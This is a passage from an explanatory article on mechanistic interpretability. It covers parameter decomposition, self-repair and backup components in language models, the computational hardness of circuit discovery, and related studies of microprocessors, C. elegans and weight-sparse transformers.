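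Parameter decomposition does handle one kind of ambiguity between layers. When we rewrite the linear network $BAx$ as $(BM^{-1})(MA)x$, as before, each subcomponent $UV^\top$ of $A$ becomes $(MU)V^\top$, and each subcomponent $UV^\top$ of $B$ becomes $U(V^\top M^{-1})$. Removing corresponding subcomponents has the same effect on the output in both networks, so the same subcomponents are necessary on the same inputs. This argument doesn't cover changes that move a nonlinear step from one layer to another.

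### Outputs and data still affect the pieces

The minimal decomposition of the doubling layer from the start of this section changes if the data change, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose each input has one zero, as in $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each input now needs both of the matrices in the original sum. Putting each 2 in its own matrix is better, because each input then needs only one matrix.

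The choice of output also affects whether the method separates two mechanisms. In the four-bit network, we could put all the weights that help to compute $a$ in one component and all those for $b$ in another, leaving the output unit's constant of −1 in place. If the output is $y = a \text{ AND } b$, the network needs both components on the four inputs where $y$ is 1 and neither on the other twelve, where removing weights still gives 0. Because the network always needs both or neither, the method gives no reason to separate them. If we instead take $a$ and $b$ as the outputs, the network needs each component on eight inputs but both on only four, which is a reason to separate them. If we then test only inputs whose second pair of bits repeats the first, that reason disappears, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal and the network again needs both components or neither.

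In the language model, the output was all the next-token probabilities, and the data came from the Pile. A subcomponent counted as important at a position if removing it would noticeably change any of those probabilities. When the researchers considered only the probability of "her", far fewer subcomponents were important. The choice of text could also have an effect, though a less visible one. If some weights matter only for a kind of text that the training data don't include, VPD doesn't need a subcomponent for them, and they could end up in the remainder, which the method treats as unnecessary on every input.

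Tests on other text and by other researchers would help show how much of a decomposition reflects the model. Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey worked on all three methods and also corrected APD's result on the 100-function task. The 2026 study mentions earlier work that used this family of methods to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2 small. It also says that nobody applying the stochastic method had measured whether the output is preserved under adversarial ablations.

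## How well do these methods work in densely connected systems?

Most of the methods described so far change part of a network and measure the effect on the output. The result is easy to interpret if the rest of the network behaves as before. In a densely connected network, though, many later components take the changed value as input, so their outputs change too.

### When removing a part changes nothing

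Suppose a network receives a positive number $u$ and has two hidden units. The first copies the input, so $h_1 = u$. The second computes $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(u - h_1)$, which is whatever part of the input the first has failed to pass on. The output is $h_1 + h_2$. For $u = 3$, removing units gives these results:

| Removed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First unit | 0 | 3 | 3 |
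| Second unit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two units can each compensate for the loss of the other, a researcher who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. This compensation is called *self-repair*.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The first was how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The second was how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. They expected the second to be at least as large as the first, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that rely on it, but the second was smaller for most prompts and layers.

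Two changes explained the gap. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested might teach models to keep backups.

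In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this compensation across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, though on some tokens the model did better without the head. It varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

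Part of the compensation comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and the head's direct contribution changes by $\Delta$, a head in the last layer changes the logit by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta.$$

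Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so the small change of scale offsets more than half of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

They traced another part to individual MLP units that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later unit responds by adding $-0.7x$, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few units often accounted for much of the compensation, but these units differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

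### Finding the backups

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the "Mary and John" task, shows how much single ablations can miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small normally scores the right name 2.57 logits above the other name. Removing all three main name-mover heads reduces this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

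Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always tell a silent backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore measures each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. If $\mathcal{E}(u)$ is the size of the change in output from removing candidate $u$, and $\mathcal{E}(u \mid S)$ is the size of the change once the set $S$ has already gone, the score is

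$$\mathcal{E}(u \mid S) - \mathcal{E}(u).$$

In the two-unit example, removing $h_2$ has no effect while $h_1$ is present but lowers the output by 3 after $h_1$ is removed. Removing an irrelevant unit has no effect in either case.

In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. But someone has to supply the main set first. If every member of that set has a backup, a search that removes one component at a time may never find it.

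In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked whether compensation changes with model size. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and measured how much each remaining part of the model compensated. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads removed, the total compensation was 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed 0.14.

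The researchers then compared Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters compensated for slightly more than the whole loss, while the one with 12 billion compensated for only about 0.12 logits. One reason was that the smaller model normally suppressed the right answer by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so there was more suppression to remove. They saw a similar trend in the OPT models.

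Ablation may therefore be more informative for this circuit in larger models, although the result covers only one task. Chinchilla 7B recovered far more in the earlier study, where McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers and tested the model on facts. Model size alone isn't enough to predict the amount of compensation.

### A response that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is part of a model's normal behaviour, although the term suggests a mechanism that switches on after damage. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP units carried more than half of the measured difference between the two verdicts. The researchers changed this signal by degrees instead of deleting it, using a scale $\lambda$ on which 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value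 for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between.

For another component $r$, they found that its contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ counteracts the signal, so weakening the signal shifts that component's contribution toward the verdict. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at values in between fairly well. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not apply to the rest of the model.

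This account is compatible with silent backups. A component with $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes nothing at the normal value of the signal, 2 at the halfway point and 4 when the signal is reversed. Similarly, the second unit in the two-unit network is silent in a normal run, but its value rises by 1 for every 1 the researcher subtracts from $h_1$. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

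If the response is proportional to the change in a component, small changes can reveal that response before a full ablation does. However, most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task. The response is also proportional only within the signal's normal range, and deleting a component can push the signal outside that range.

Components also counteract one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern, which appeared gradually during training. GPT-2 doesn't show it but still compensates for removed components on the IOI task, so this correction can't explain all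 self-repair.

A researcher looking for an intermediate representation may therefore find a real feature in one layer's output that disappears at the next, so later layers may have little chance to use it. Reading the residual stream one layer later would show what remains.

### How serious is self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda point out that underestimating a component's effect is tolerable in a circuit search, where the aim is only to determine whether the component matters. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. If a head's true effect is 100 times the typical one and compensation hides 70% of it, the measured effect is still 30 times the typical one.

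That reply works well for partial compensation but not for the name movers, where removing three heads together barely affected the answer. Joint ablation handles such cases only if the researcher knows what to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Each set needs its own test, and the number of possible sets of all sizes doubles with every extra head.

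### Which circuits can a search find?

A faster computer or a cleverer search may not solve this problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied what any search could achieve in an MLP whose individual units are the nodes. They sorted questions about circuits into those that an algorithm can answer in *polynomial time*, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and those for which there is probably no such algorithm.

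| Question, for given inputs | Efficient method for every network? |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most $k$ units that gives the right output alone? | Probably not |
| Can removing at most $k$ units change the output? | Probably not |
| Can patching at most $k$ units produce a chosen output? | Probably not |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ units from a chosen set? | Only if the set is small |
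| Which units respond to one group of inputs but not another? | Yes |
| Can we find a working circuit and one unit it can't do without? | Yes |

The first three questions are *NP-complete*, so an efficient method for any one of them would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Trying every circuit takes too long even in a small network. Fifty units form about $10^{15}$ subsets, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

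The first question remains hard even for shallow networks and small circuits, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Finding a circuit that works on all possible inputs is probably harder still. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on the tested prompts but fail on others.

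The last question in the table is easy because it only requires finding a working circuit with at least one necessary unit. Suppose the full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. If we delete units one by one, the output must go wrong at some point. The units left just before that deletion form a working circuit, and the deleted unit is necessary to it. A network of 1,000 units takes at most 1,000 deletions. The result is a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which may still contain many unnecessary units.

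A circuit may not be minimal even if removing any single unit breaks it. Suppose three units add 1, 5 and −5 to an output that should be 1. Removing any one of them gives the wrong answer, so all three look essential, but removing the second and third together leaves the correct output, 1. A greedy search such as ACDC can stop at the larger circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that probably no method that runs as quickly can find minimal ones.

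These worst-case results show that no efficient method is likely to work on every network. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and trained networks may be easier. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a three-unit network is NP-complete, yet gradient descent successfully trains enormous networks. Software for other NP-complete problems also solves many large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest adapting it for circuits.

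Adolfi and colleagues don't think the evidence so far favours the optimistic view, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful, too large or sensitive to small choices. But some of those failures have causes other than the difficulty of the search. For example, a circuit can change because the researcher used a different output measure. Some of the proofs also use binary inputs and outputs, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate agreement with the output for later work.

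A researcher can also look for a weaker but still useful result, such as one unit whose removal reliably breaks a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated ways to discover circuits with provable guarantees. Even a perfect search might not produce a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues searched a tiny XOR network exhaustively and found 85 working circuits.

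### A microprocessor with no secrets

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete access to a system is enough to understand it. They applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand at every level and that was used in early home computers and games consoles. Using a simulation, they had access to its full wiring and the state of every transistor while it ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

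One experiment removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. For 1,565 transistors, removal had no effect on any game, while for 1,560 it stopped all three. Some of the others affected only one game, but no transistor in the chip is specific to a game such as *Donkey Kong*. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two bits, and one game may happen to need that job at start-up when the others don't.

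Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the screen's brightness, measured average activity over regions of the chip, and searched for patterns shared by many transistors. They found real regularities, including signals related to the chip's clock, but these analyses didn't reveal how the processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in different places and picks out the few that have only display problems. All of these computers have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

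An important weakness of the chip experiment is its choice of inputs and outputs. The three games are programs that the same processor reads from memory, so asking which transistors are responsible for a game confuses the processor with its input. Better inputs would be single instructions and the numbers they act on, and better outputs would be the resulting contents of the processor's registers. Removing a transistor might then disrupt addition but not copying, which would reveal much more about what that transistor does.

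The chip also differs from brains and artificial networks. Engineers designed it so that a clock coordinates its parts and any program can use them. Brains and artificial networks get their structure from evolution, development or training, and their parts may specialise in ways that suit these methods better. Artificial networks also allow experiments such as interchange interventions, which test a proposed algorithm instead of just identifying the parts that matter.

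The study shows that several standard analyses can give plausible results without revealing how a processor works, even when no data are missing, though it doesn't rule out learning this from experiments. A method needs testing on systems whose workings are already known, as Miller and colleagues did with transformers compiled from programs.

### Signals that the wiring doesn't show

The wiring diagram of a nervous system may also leave out some connections. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers mapped their synapses decades ago. This makes it one of the best animals for testing whether wiring alone is enough to predict how signals travel.

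Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head while recording calcium levels, a sign of neural activity, across the brain. For each pair, they could see whether activating one neuron made the other respond, and how strongly, how quickly and in which direction. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons.

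The measured responses differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because of *extrasynaptic signalling*, in which neurons release chemicals that reach other neurons without a synapse between them. By testing mutant worms in which this signalling was impaired, the researchers found many cases where it produced quick responses in other neurons, sometimes in under a second and often without a direct connection in the wiring diagram. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than anatomy did.

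An intermediate representation based on wiring alone could therefore miss a route from input to output. A set of neurons might look like a cut in the graph while a chemical signal goes around it. Further analysis of the wiring diagram would not reveal the missing edge. Additional measurements can help, and *TWISP* describes a worm engineered to make this kind of experiment easier.

The atlas also has limits as a guide to function. A signal may have reached the second neuron through several others, so an entry isn't necessarily a direct connection. The experiments also activated neurons one at a time. If a neuron fires only when two others are active together, activating either alone has no effect on it, just as restoring one input of an AND gate does nothing while the other is 0. The atlas measures how far a disturbance spreads, but researchers still have to find out what the worm uses the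 signal for.

Simulations can connect the two kinds of evidence. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates simulated neurons one at a time and compares the responses with the data from Randi and colleagues. A wiring model that gives the wrong responses needs different connection strengths or signs, or additional connections.

An artificial network has no chemicals acting outside its graph, and its code lists every operation, so a researcher can draw a graph that includes every route. But the graphs in published circuit studies usually leave out some routes. In the normalisation example, removing one head changed the contribution of every other component, even those that never read the head's output. A graph that treats the normalisation divisor as fixed has no edges for this effect. A researcher can add them, but the graph would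 then connect almost every component to every other.

### Training networks to have fewer connections

Many of these difficulties would be smaller in a network with fewer connections. Such a network would have fewer routes for backup signals and a smaller graph to search, and it might have narrower cuts. Ordinary training leaves even the best clusters heavily entangled, so researchers have tried changing the training.

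Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark took an idea from the brain in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, and most connections in the brain are short. In *brain-inspired modular training*, each unit of an artificial network has a position in space, and training penalises long connections. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two units and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, the penalty is proportional to

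$$\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|.$$

A weight of 2 adds 1 to the penalty if the units it connects are 0.5 apart, but 6 if they are 3 apart. Training can reduce the penalty by weakening a connection or by using a nearby unit instead. Gradient descent can't easily move a whole function from one unit to another, so the method also swaps the positions of two units in the same layer, along with their connections, when this shortens the wiring. The swap doesn't change what the network computes.

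In small networks, the result is often visible in a drawing of the network. For example, when a network computes two unrelated functions, its connections can separate into two groups. The method worked on formulas, simple algorithmic tasks and handwritten digits, which are all far simpler than language. A group of nearby units also may not have one recognisable role. Golechha and colleagues separated clusters completely and found they were still no more specialised than ordinary ones.

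In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) restricted small language models more directly. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. If a matrix connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, keeping one weight in a thousand leaves each receiving unit with an average of one incoming connection instead of 1,000.

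They then pruned sparse and dense models to find the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average, though the models had similar losses on their training text. Removing only the units in the sparse models' circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. If these models had strong backups that allowed self-repair, as GPT-2 small does for its name movers, the removal would have done little harm.

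A small circuit can still be hard to understand, but there is some evidence that individual weights are easier to explain in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the ordinary model Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, the many zero weights needed no explanation, and a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's tests. This wasn't true of the nonzero weights in the dense models.

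Making a model of a given size sparser generally makes it less capable, because weights held at zero can't help with prediction. Larger sparse models improve the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but the researchers hadn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and the most capable language models are far larger. The 16-fold reduction also comes from simple tasks, and a behaviour that draws on many facts or skills may need a large circuit however sparse the model is.

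### Does a sparse model explain a dense one?

A sparse model trained separately is a replacement for a dense model. If the two have equal loss, they predict text about equally well on average, but they may make different mistakes. Even networks that give the same output for every input can use different intermediate values, as the two formulas for XOR showed. Using a circuit from the sparse model to explain the dense one therefore requires separate evidence that the two work alike.

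Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one with *bridges*, which are linear maps that translate between the two models' activations at corresponding layers. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together. The training also required mixed models to work. For example, the first layers might be dense, with a bridge into the sparse layers and another back to the dense ones.

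If such mixtures predict text well, the two models can exchange usable information at the bridges. This is stronger evidence than equal loss, because the sparse layer has to accept the dense model's intermediate values and return ones that the rest of the dense model can use. But this tests the models only where the bridges connect them. If the dense layer computes XOR by one formula and the sparse layer by the other, every mixed model will still give the right answer.

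A bridged circuit is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the dense model. A researcher could change one value in the sparse circuit, translate the change through a bridge and apply it to the dense model. The hypothesis gains support if the dense model's output changes as the sparse circuit predicts on inputs not used to train the bridge. Someone who only needs an interpretable system could use the sparse model itself, if its lower capability is acceptable.
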